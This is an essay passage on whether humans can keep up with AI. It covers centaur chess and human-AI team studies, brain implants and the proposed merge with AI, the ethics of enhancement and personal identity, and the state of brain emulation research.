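In the deciding game of the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games, with a pawn advance he had found in another player's correspondence game. Later in the game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The team instead moved its queen to interfere with the only plan that made sense for Black, and won.

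They also knew about the horizon effect. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and may misjudge a position if something decisive happens just beyond that limit. In a 2014 game, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice, but the sacrifice would have paid off only about ten moves later. His engines evaluated the position as drawn, and he trusted them and settled for an equal endgame. In Nickel's tests, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves. Stockfish took three minutes, and once someone entered the first few moves by hand, it found the sacrifice in about thirty seconds. A person who suspected that the check was strong could therefore have shortened the search considerably.

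Human ideas remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and the rules allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game Edwards played in 2017 against the Russian correspondence champion. He had prepared a move that looked like a blunder to people and engines because Black seemed to win a piece. Only a deeper search revealed the bishop sacrifice that refuted Black's reply. But in the world final that began in 2020, which Edwards won, one of his long plans took 37 moves to get one pawn to advance one square. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

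### Why the contribution shrank

Software now does most of these jobs. Players can look up evaluations of practically any opening move, and tables give perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. Engines with neural networks judge slow plans much better than earlier engines did. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes the human's usual role as deciding which program to believe when programs disagreed. Engines have become more varied, so that decision matters again, but a program now makes it.

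A person operating a chess engine is slower than the engine alone and sometimes enters the wrong move. These drawbacks were acceptable while people regularly found moves that engines missed. By 2017, one engine developer was warning players that a slip of the mouse could matter more than anything else they did. A centaur can avoid bad human judgement by always playing the engine's move, but then the human only enters the moves, and does so slowly.

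Correspondence chess results show the same change over a longer period. The figures for the first 30 world finals come from CCLA, an American correspondence league, and the figures for the current final come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
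| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of the 54% of games finished by August 2026 |

The few recent wins mostly have little to do with ideas. In the 32nd final, which Edwards won, one player accounted for 13 of the 17 losses, and one of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. In late 2023, Uski's *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) recorded 55 draws and no wins in the 33rd final. A month later there were nine wins, apparently because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov had died with games unfinished. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) reports that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. Organisers have begun testing a system that gives extra credit to the player with more material in a drawn game.

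A high draw rate doesn't prove that the humans add nothing, since two excellent teams would also draw. Draws have become more common in unaided chess too. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. But if people still added much to their engines, we would expect the better players to beat the others occasionally.

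### Scott Alexander's argument against merging

Some people hope to keep up with AI by merging with it, perhaps through brain implants. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander uses chess to argue against this. He notes that people have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. He argues that merging with AI would be far harder because it would mean rewiring the whole brain, and that a calculator in your head is not much better than one in your hand. Even a successful merger, in his view, would soon be worse than AI alone. Teams of humans and chess engines could beat engines alone for about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, and Alexander writes that there may be a similar period in which cyborgs are better than either humans or AIs. He expects that period to end before anyone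 knows how to build the cyborgs.

The figure of ten years is probably too low. Centaurs were still ahead in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue won, and in 2017 Edwards was still finding moves that engines could not. A longer period would give surgeons more time, but the argument still holds if the advantage ends before mergers become possible. We can't learn from chess whether it will, because that depends on how quickly brain surgery and AI improve.

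It's also unclear how far the evidence from chess applies to other work. In the comments on *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a reader objected that chess, unlike most human activities, has limited options and no hidden information. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen were the ones telling everybody to generalise from centaurs. That is a fair complaint about Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection. A chess engine has the full position, but a doctor may notice a patient's limp that nobody has entered into the computer.

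### Human-AI teams outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

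The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Teams beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they got 90%. With the same set-up, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

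This broadly supports Alexander, but chess doesn't fit the pattern perfectly. Engines were already stronger than the best humans by 2005, yet centaurs still beat them for some years. Practice may explain the difference. Freestyle players had studied their engines' weaknesses for years, while many people in the experiments were students or online workers who had probably never used the system before. The human also had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations, and only three experiments divided the work in advance between person and machine, so other ways of sharing the work might produce better results. Tasks that involved creating text, images or other content showed a small average gain over the better partner working alone (*g* = 0.19), though it could have been due to chance.

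The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. As models improve, AI alone should outperform people alone on more tasks, and in the experiments, adding a person to such tasks made the results worse. It is less clear whether mathematics in 2026 belongs in this group. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but one success can't show how much each of them contributed. Measuring that would take the comparison Vaccaro and her colleagues required, with the mathematician and the model also working separately on similar problems. Mathematicians may also contribute by deciding which problems are worth solving, which nobody needs to do in chess.

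Even if Alexander is right, merging with AI might still be worthwhile. He accepts that people who merged would be slightly less far behind AI than everyone else, and someone competing with other people for a job might want that advantage.

### Rules about help

Chess rules separate humans from engines without relying on a theory of what a human is. Ordinary tournaments forbid players to consult an engine during a game, computer championships are for programs, and correspondence chess lets players use engines. A player who consults an engine on her laptop could therefore be competing legitimately in one event and cheating in another. When people suspected in 2005 that a famous grandmaster had secretly helped Cramton and Stephen, Kasparov joked that the rules would probably have allowed help from the devil.

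The rules restrict when players may get help, but not where their ideas come from. A grandmaster may memorise twenty moves of engine analysis in the morning and play them all that afternoon, but may not look up a single move during the game. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. The phone made his case easy to judge, and FIDE later took away his title.

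To detect cheating, officials may have to rely on how closely a player's moves match an engine's. This evidence is hard to interpret because players train with engines, and Kasparov had noticed by 2010 that humans were starting to play more like computers. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* links to rankings of human and computer performances but leaves out the one based on agreement with an engine, because the presence of some humans on it was sensitive. A close match can justify suspicion, but it can't show whether the player had help during the game or simply studied well.

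These rules also protect human players from a competition they would lose. Engines were stronger than Carlsen throughout his reign as champion, but they could not take his title or prize money. Most translators have no such protection from machine translation. An undetectable implant that ran a chess engine would make the rule against computer help very hard to enforce, but a player with one would clearly be cheating, even though they would still be human by ancestry.

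## Brain implants and the plan to merge with AI

Today's brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and turn it into commands for a machine. They mostly help paralysed people do what others do with their hands and voices, and no surgeon can yet implant an AI system such as a chess engine. But several companies hope to go much further and join people's minds to AI. If they succeeded, humans and AI might stop being two sides, or a few humans might join the AI side.

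### What implants can do now

Noland Arbaugh, an Arizona man, was paralysed from the neck down in 2016 and spent eight years operating a screen with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed thin threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE, describes this as having AI "fused right into his brain". That is misleading, because only the electrodes are in his brain. Any chatbot he talks to runs on a company's computers, as it does for everyone else.

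More than 30 people had Neuralink implants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial may be open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and doesn't restore movement or natural speech.

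Engineers often rate these devices in bits per second, which is roughly how much choice a user can express each second. Picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 once a second would be about 10 bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford study the best volunteer managed 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Able-bodied people usually manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several Neuralink users have now done better than that, one of them within his first week, and some type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a slower but very accurate system that let one participant type 22 words a minute at home, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

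Other companies record from different places or aim to restore speech. In September 2026 Paradromics, a Texas company, announced that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to speak in real time through a computer. She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its device through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain. Ten people have received the first version, one of them more than five years ago, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). In November the company paused enrollment for the second version because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics.

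Most of these devices only read from the brain, and merging with AI would presumably require writing to it as well. Shani Alexander reports a modest example of both in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*. A stroke patient's implant, made by the company Cortec, stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer.

The best implants have roughly caught up with a computer mouse, but people typing with them are still much slower than people talking, who manage about 150 words a minute. Implants can greatly help people who can't move or speak, but they would give a healthy person almost no advantage in a competition with AI. Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second, but only in pre-clinical tests, not in people. The company also fairly points out that a device can achieve a higher rate by waiting longer before it responds. Its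 own system reached 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, but 100 with a delay of 11. Long delays would ruin a conversation, but anyone making a demonstration video can edit them out.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, wants to build an interface that healthy people would choose to use. In January 2026 it announced $252 million of funding, some of it from OpenAI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and expects AI to help interpret what users intend from weak, noisy signals.

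Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and the deeper a surgeon pushes them, the more tissue they can damage. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain from outside the tissue, but on its own it shows less clearly what neurons are doing. So the company hopes to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain and perhaps one day outside the head.

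Most of this technology doesn't exist yet in a usable form. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* notes that no current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and that enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another founder, expects the work to take many years. Like its rivals, the company will begin with patients. Its co-founder Sumner Norman thinks that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so the device that restores one person's lost ability could later give someone else a new one.

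### Why Altman and Musk want people to merge

Altman made the case for merging with AI in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post he wrote years before he had a company to pursue it. He argued that people will build AI smarter than themselves unless they destroy themselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thought merging was "probably our best-case scenario", since everybody would then be on one team.

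Musk's version is more about speed. Since 2016 he has warned that superintelligent AI could leave people in the position of house cats, and has blamed the slow connection between people and computers. A person can take in a picture almost at once but has to reply by typing with two thumbs. He thinks people could keep up with AI if the link were fast enough. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live* similarly concludes that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without some "fusion of man and machine".

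Neither argument is as strong as it seems. Altman's assumes that AI would want dominance, which is disputed, and that a merger would produce a single team, though humans belong to one species and still fight each other. He used "merge" extremely broadly. He counted people's dependence on phones and social media as its beginning, and suggested that it might take the form of "really close friends with a chatbot". A merger that loose may well have begun, but it wouldn't prevent a conflict, because close friends can still want the same job.

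Musk's argument would work if the connection were the bottleneck. It often is for typing, but for harder work the bottleneck is more likely to be the thinking. A chess amateur with an instant link to an engine would just pass on its moves faster. Musk himself has sounded less hopeful about where people will end up. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not merely a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. By 2025, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he thought humanity increasingly appeared to be a boot loader.

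### Controlling a device and sharing a thought

Arbaugh knows what he wants before the computer moves the cursor. The software only has to recognise his intention, which it can do from a tiny part of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is plenty for controlling a cursor but far too little for reading thoughts, which involve many areas at once. Aleph has a reason to stress this because it is developing a rival technology, but nobody seems to have built an implant that reads thoughts in general.

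Sharing thought with an AI would also change who makes the decisions. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 at Conduit, a company training models to turn brain activity into text without surgery. Someone wearing a headband looks at plots made by an AI agent and is confused by the labels. A model turns this vague feeling into a request, and the agent relabels the plots. Later, while making coffee, the wearer briefly thinks about a lunch guest, and the agent decides to update a chart in case it's useful over lunch.

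Bashkansky intends this to be attractive, and it is for charts. But the model wrote the instruction based on the wearer's mood. If the wearer had felt a flash of anger at a colleague and the agent had sent an email, it would be hard to say whether the wearer had decided to send it.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns a similar worry into a simple model. Let Φ_H be the amount of information that a natural brain can process, and ΔΦ′ the amount that an attached machine adds. The total, Φ_H + ΔΦ′, can grow without limit. But Kitamura assumes that people really consent to a decision only if their own brain does the processing that settles it. The brain can't exchange more information with the machine than it can handle, so the flow between them, I_flow, is at most Φ_H. The capacity for real consent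 is then

I_BMI = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H),

where *g* is some function that increases with both quantities. The right-hand side doesn't include ΔΦ′, so a better machine can't raise the limit. Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, in which case it must pass any fixed limit eventually. Even raising the limit would only buy time. If AI's ability doubled every year, for example, a tenfold increase would last a little over three years.

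The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it depends mostly on the one about consent. A company director can consent to a contract after reading only a good summary, so a limited brain might still supervise a great deal, though the director has to trust whoever wrote the summary. Kitamura proposes adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, which would increase the capacity of the brain itself. But Kitamura also assumes that the more tissue surgeons add, the greater the risk that the patient becomes someone else.

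### One hundred small replacements

Suppose that over thirty years a retired bus driver named Ruth has a hundred operations. These are some of them:

| Operation | What surgeons do | What her neighbours notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fit a cochlear implant to do the work of damaged cells in her ear | She hears the doorbell again |
| 10 | Put electrodes in her motor cortex after a stroke | She can send messages |
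| 25 | Graft new neurons where the stroke killed tissue | Her hand is steadier |
| 50 | Replace failing memory tissue with electronics | She remembers their names |
| 75 | Replace most of the areas she uses for speech and planning | Nothing |
| 100 | Replace her last living neurons | Nothing |

Surgeons can already do the first and tenth operations. The 25th is speculative, but a patent that Neuralink received in November 2026 describes something comparable, an interface made of neurons that would grow into the brain from its surface (Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026)). The later operations are still fiction.

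It would be odd to say that any one operation ended Ruth's humanity, since she wakes up from each with the same sense of humor and the same opinion of her sister. This is the sorites puzzle again. If no single operation makes her stop being human, she is still human after the hundredth.

But someone who feels sure that an entirely electronic Ruth isn't human can use the same premise in reverse. If she isn't human after the 100th operation, she wasn't human after the 99th, and so on back to when she was driving a bus. The premise implies only that Ruth is human both before the first operation and after the last, or at neither time. It doesn't show which, and anyone who thinks she is human at one time but not the other has to reject it.

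We have good reasons to distrust this reasoning. An employee who took a 1% pay cut a hundred times would end up with about 37% of her original salary (0.99¹⁰⁰), even if no single cut seemed worth resigning over. Small differences between people and machines add up in the same way. So the series is good evidence that there is no exact natural line between human and not human, but not that the two ends are alike.

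The series also doesn't connect Ruth to a chatbot. After the last operation she still remembers her mother and was still born to her, and neither is true of a language model. To turn her into one, surgeons would need a different series of operations that also removed her memories and attachments, and at least some of those steps would be easy to object to.

What the new parts do also matters a lot. If each works exactly like the tissue it replaces, Ruth ends up no quicker and hasn't kept up with AI. If each makes her 5% faster, she ends up 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as fast, and an hour's conversation with a neighbour would feel to her like five and a half days. Altman and Musk need something like the second series, but people who find the gradual story reassuring are usually imagining the first.

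### The transhumanist and critical posthumanist accounts

Transhumanists mostly accept Ruth's operations as a continuation of what people have always done. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes them as believing that humans will become posthuman by degrees, along the same scale on which apes became human. The central capacities in Nick Bostrom's definition of a posthuman are healthy lifespan, cognition, and the ability to have and respond to emotions. By this definition the faster Ruth is posthuman. The exact-replacement Ruth has no living neurons left, but she might not be posthuman unless her new parts also keep her healthy for centuries.

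Bostrom also thinks that a person could survive becoming posthuman, much as a child survives growing up. He suggests that this is more plausible if the change is gradual, is freely chosen at each stage, adds abilities without removing old ones, and leaves the person with most of her memories, relationships and basic wishes. Ruth could check her operations against this list, and the faster Ruth may have trouble keeping her relationships.

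Critical posthumanists have a different reason for blurring the line between humans and machines. They think it was never sharp. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), Donna Haraway used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to argue that feminists and socialists didn't need a pure or natural identity to act together and could instead form alliances across differences. She admitted that cyborgs came out of the military and capitalism, but argued that they needn't serve the purposes of either.

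N. Katherine Hayles accepts that people think with the help of machines, but objects to the idea that a mind is information that could exist without a body. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) was partly a reaction to Hans Moravec's descriptions of moving a mind into a computer. Hayles would probably object that the surgeons have kept Ruth's answers the same, but their test leaves out the body. A person also gets tired and hungry and will die, and much of what she cares about depends on this.

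The philosopher Andy Clark thinks the line between people and their tools is blurred even without surgery. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he wants to go somewhere, and Inga, who remembers them unaided. They argued that if Otto always has the notebook, can use it easily and trusts it without question, then it is part of his memory just as Inga's brain tissue is part of hers. Clark later called people "natural-born cyborgs". On this view, if Ruth relied on a diary before her first operation, her mind already extended beyond her skull.

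The case for counting a chatbot as part of its user's mind is weaker than the case for Otto's notebook. Otto wrote the entries himself and had endorsed them before he looked them up. A chatbot can give its user an answer she has never considered, and its developer can change its answers overnight. A chatbot that only looked up her own notes would be more like Otto's notebook.

These accounts lead to different politics. If a warehouse offered its workers implants that made them faster, a transhumanist would ask whether the implants were safe and whether workers were free to accept or refuse them. Someone influenced by Haraway would ask who owned the implants, who profited, and why the warehouse needed people to move so quickly. Clark's claim would matter most when a worker resigned. If the implant had become part of her mind, the company couldn't simply switch it off the way it would take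 back a uniform.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

A merger meant to prevent a struggle between two kinds could create one. Nicholas Agar made this case against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010), as part of a broader argument:

1. People's values depend on what they are. They have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would make them into something else. Agar calls this species-relativism.
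2. Radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from those of ordinary people.
3. Their abilities would be so far beyond ordinary understanding that they would threaten people's freedom even if they meant well.
4. Nobody has a duty to create beings that could replace or govern them.

The third step is the most persuasive. Even if the faster Ruth wanted only the best for her town, the council would find it hard to check her advice, and might eventually just do as she said.

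Robert Sparrow, in *The perils of post persons*, adds a problem about moral status. Many philosophers think how much a being counts depends on its interests. If enhanced beings lived for hundreds of centuries or had pleasures we can't imagine, they might have more or stronger interests than we do. On this view, rescuers at a sinking ferry might have to save them first. Ordinary people could then lose out even if enhanced beings treated everyone as morality required.

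Gizmodo's *Beyond the human race and human racism* rejects this kind of fear as prejudice against people who haven't arrived yet and who will be "us and our children". It points out that advocates of enhancement propose only people who could talk to ordinary humans and deal with them morally. That is only a little comforting, because European colonists could talk to the people whose land they took.

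### Hughes's reply

James Hughes, a transhumanist and one of the four thinkers Agar's book argued against, now thinks Agar described a real danger. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) argues that Agar's case holds against superintelligent machines but fails against people who change gradually. Spectacles, vaccines and cochlear implants all altered what human bodies could do, and none of them produced a new species with its own interests. A woman who gets an implant for dementia and then a gene therapy against ageing is "still someone's daughter", and she votes, pays taxes and grieves like everyone else.

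Hughes argues that machines have no such ties. Possible machine minds vary much more than the minds evolution has produced among mammals, and companies are bringing them into society all at once, for profit, without understanding them. He recommends what he calls a conservative immigration policy. A machine could eventually gain legal standing if it turned out to be conscious and earned people's trust, but it should not have that standing from the start.

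Hughes is right that relationships matter more than what someone is made of. Most people would trust their grandmother after she got a memory implant more than they would trust a stranger's software, and with good reason, since they've known her for decades. But his reply depends on enhancement being gradual and reasonably equal, and it might not be either.

Gradual changes can still be bad. Agar, in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives the example of dementia, which would be terrifying if it came suddenly but is still worth preventing when it comes slowly. Hughes could answer that dementia is bad at every stage, while each of Ruth's operations helps her. That's true, but the operations can still contribute to an outcome that is bad for her neighbours, who weren't asked.

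Some enhancement could be sudden. In the same exchange, the philosopher John Danaher suggests that genetic changes to embryos would avoid some of Agar's worries, because the children would be posthuman from birth and would never have to fear turning into someone with different wishes. But this creates a problem for Hughes, since it would leave a gap between one generation and the next. Implants could also produce a sudden change, even if people got them one at a time, because a software update could improve a million people with similar hardware on the same night.

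Cost is a more immediate reason to expect inequality. If the necessary gene therapy costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, most people won't be early customers. Companies usually want more customers, and Merge Labs says it wants as many users as possible, so Torres (2026) seems too confident in assuming, in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, that the rich would keep a merger to themselves. But a ten-year delay in wider access could be enough for early users to secure the best jobs and a lot of property. Others might then feel they had to merge too. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors anticipate a future in which people are willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

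Hughes wants democracies to regulate enhancement and distribute it fairly, which would address much of this. But he also argues that billionaires already behave like Agar's hostile posthumans, since money gives them superhuman power and they see their interests as separate from everyone else's. If so, being born to human parents and paying taxes doesn't guarantee shared interests, and the democracies he relies on have failed to restrain even people without implants. The example instead supports the conclusion that great inequality of power separates people's interests, whatever their bodies are made of.

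The contrast with machines is also less sharp than Hughes makes it, because companies have improved AI through many releases over several years and people have had some time to get used to it. Hughes gives a better reason for caution when he says that we know roughly what a human being needs and fears but much less about a new machine. This supports checking machines more carefully, but it would also support checking an enhanced person once she had changed so much that familiarity with humans no longer helped us understand her.

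### Schneider on surviving a merger

Even if enhanced people stayed friendly and everyone could afford enhancement, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects in *Artificial You* (2019) that the people who signed up might not survive it. Many transhumanists think that a person is a pattern of information processing, so she could survive having her neurons replaced. But by the same theory, an enhancement that changed the pattern enough should end her.

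This is a problem for anyone who wants to merge with AI to keep up with it. Copying Ruth's neurons exactly would preserve her pattern but give her no advantage. The operations that would help her compete, by making her 131 times as fast and perhaps letting an AI do some of her thinking, would change that pattern enormously. Humanity's descendants might then do well in the competition, but the people who had the surgery might no longer exist to benefit.

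The usual reply is that people survive big changes all the time. A woman of sixty has very little in common with the baby she was. But they share a continuously living brain, whereas Ruth eventually loses hers. Someone who relies on the brain to explain why we survive growing up therefore can't promise that Ruth will survive this change.

A transhumanist could say instead that slow change is enough to preserve a person, whatever she's made of. This may be right, and the series of operations supports it better than it supported the claim that Ruth is human. Identity, unlike resemblance, can't fade over a hundred steps. If Ruth is the same person after each operation as she was before it, then she is the same person after all of them. A critic has to say either that some particular operation killed her or that survival is a matter of degree, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. The second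 answer seems better, though it would be strange to ask a patient to consent to surviving only in part.

Schneider also doubts that we can assume electronic parts would support consciousness. If they didn't, even an exact replacement might gradually end the person's consciousness. Present implants like Arbaugh's don't raise these problems, because his electrodes only read from a brain that he still has. The problems would arise if a customer like Ruth replaced or overwrote large parts of her brain. Trying it wouldn't tell us much, because whoever or whatever woke up would have Ruth's memories of choosing the operation and would say that it had gone well.

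## Brain emulations as workers and as persons

Ruth's surgeons replaced her brain a piece at a time, whereas uploading would copy all of it into software at once. Nobody can yet do this for a person, or even completely for a fly.

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

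Making an emulation takes roughly four steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Map.** Software traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.
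3. **Model.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to signals. They also need recordings from living brains, because the wiring doesn't fully determine how strongly one neuron affects another.
4. **Run.** A computer calculates the brain's activity from moment to moment, ideally while connected to a real or simulated body.

Scanning and mapping have advanced furthest. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It has more neurons than any earlier brain map, according to Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The best mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of brain and has more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). A whole mouse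 brain is about 500 times larger (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*).

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | Zigzag crawling |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Activity in a resting cortex |
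| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | No one's behaviour |

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. But even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

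Modelling is further behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. Researchers also don't know whether they can safely leave out details such as hormones or the brain cells that aren't neurons. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections. A model of worms in general can perhaps leave out these differences, but an upload of a particular person would have to reproduce them.

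### What the fly and the mouse can do

The best fly model shows how much researchers can learn from wiring. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, published it with other colleagues in 2024. It covers more than 127,000 neurons, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, to fit what they knew about feeding. The model predicted which neurons would respond when a fly tasted sugar or something touched its antennae, and experiments on real flies supported many of the predictions. But the model's neurons are very simple and fire only when stimulated.

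In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attached this model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's headline claim, but Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The fly follows a taste to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The brain model sends commands through a handful of neurons, although a real fly has over 1,000 that carry signals from brain to body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and the fly's vision has little effect on what it does. Learning and hunger are largely missing.

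Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* why a lifelike walk is weak evidence of emulation. They linked the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to the virtual body of a fly. Then they trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the virtual fly walked realistically. They think a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network they added. So Shiu's predictions about individual neurons are better evidence of emulation than Eon's video.

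The largest detailed brain simulation is of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced that they had simulated almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute (Liarokapis 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*). The researchers built the cortex from databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's. It also hasn't been shown to do anything a mouse does.

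Some projects with similar names aren't attempts at uploading. Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans can't distinguish individual neurons, so the twin would be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

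Human emulation therefore looks far off, but forecasts of it deserve little confidence. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and AI is already taking over much of the tracing that used to take people years.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Scanning destroys the brain, so the first person to upload herself would be betting her life on a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit's theory is the most encouraging for her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological. A person today is strongly connected to someone in the past if they share at least half as many direct links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, as a normal person has from one day to the next. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at ten, but overlapping chains of strong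 connections join the two. Parfit called this psychological continuity and thought its cause didn't matter. On that view, a computer could continue the uploaded person's life in the way that matters.

Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He then imagined a newer machine that leaves him alive but damages his heart. He has a few days left and can talk to his replica by video. Most people would be horrified to be the man on Earth. Parfit thought the man's prospects were about as good as ordinary survival, because someone with his memories would love his family and finish his book.

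David Chalmers finds good arguments both for and against the view that you would survive destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys your brain. Suppose a scanner could copy you without harming you. You would still be sitting in the chair, and the upload would seem to be somebody else. Destroying your brain during the scan wouldn't turn the upload into you, so destructive uploading looks like death. But if surgeons replaced your brain gradually, as they did Ruth's, and you stayed conscious throughout, you would probably survive. If they worked faster, until the process took minutes or seconds, it would be hard to say at what speed they would begin to kill you, so destructive uploading also looks like something you could survive.

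Chalmers is fairly confident about the gradual method and much less sure about the destructive one. But nobody has a workable technique for the gradual method, which he considers the safest, and every detailed map of a brain so far has come from dead tissue.

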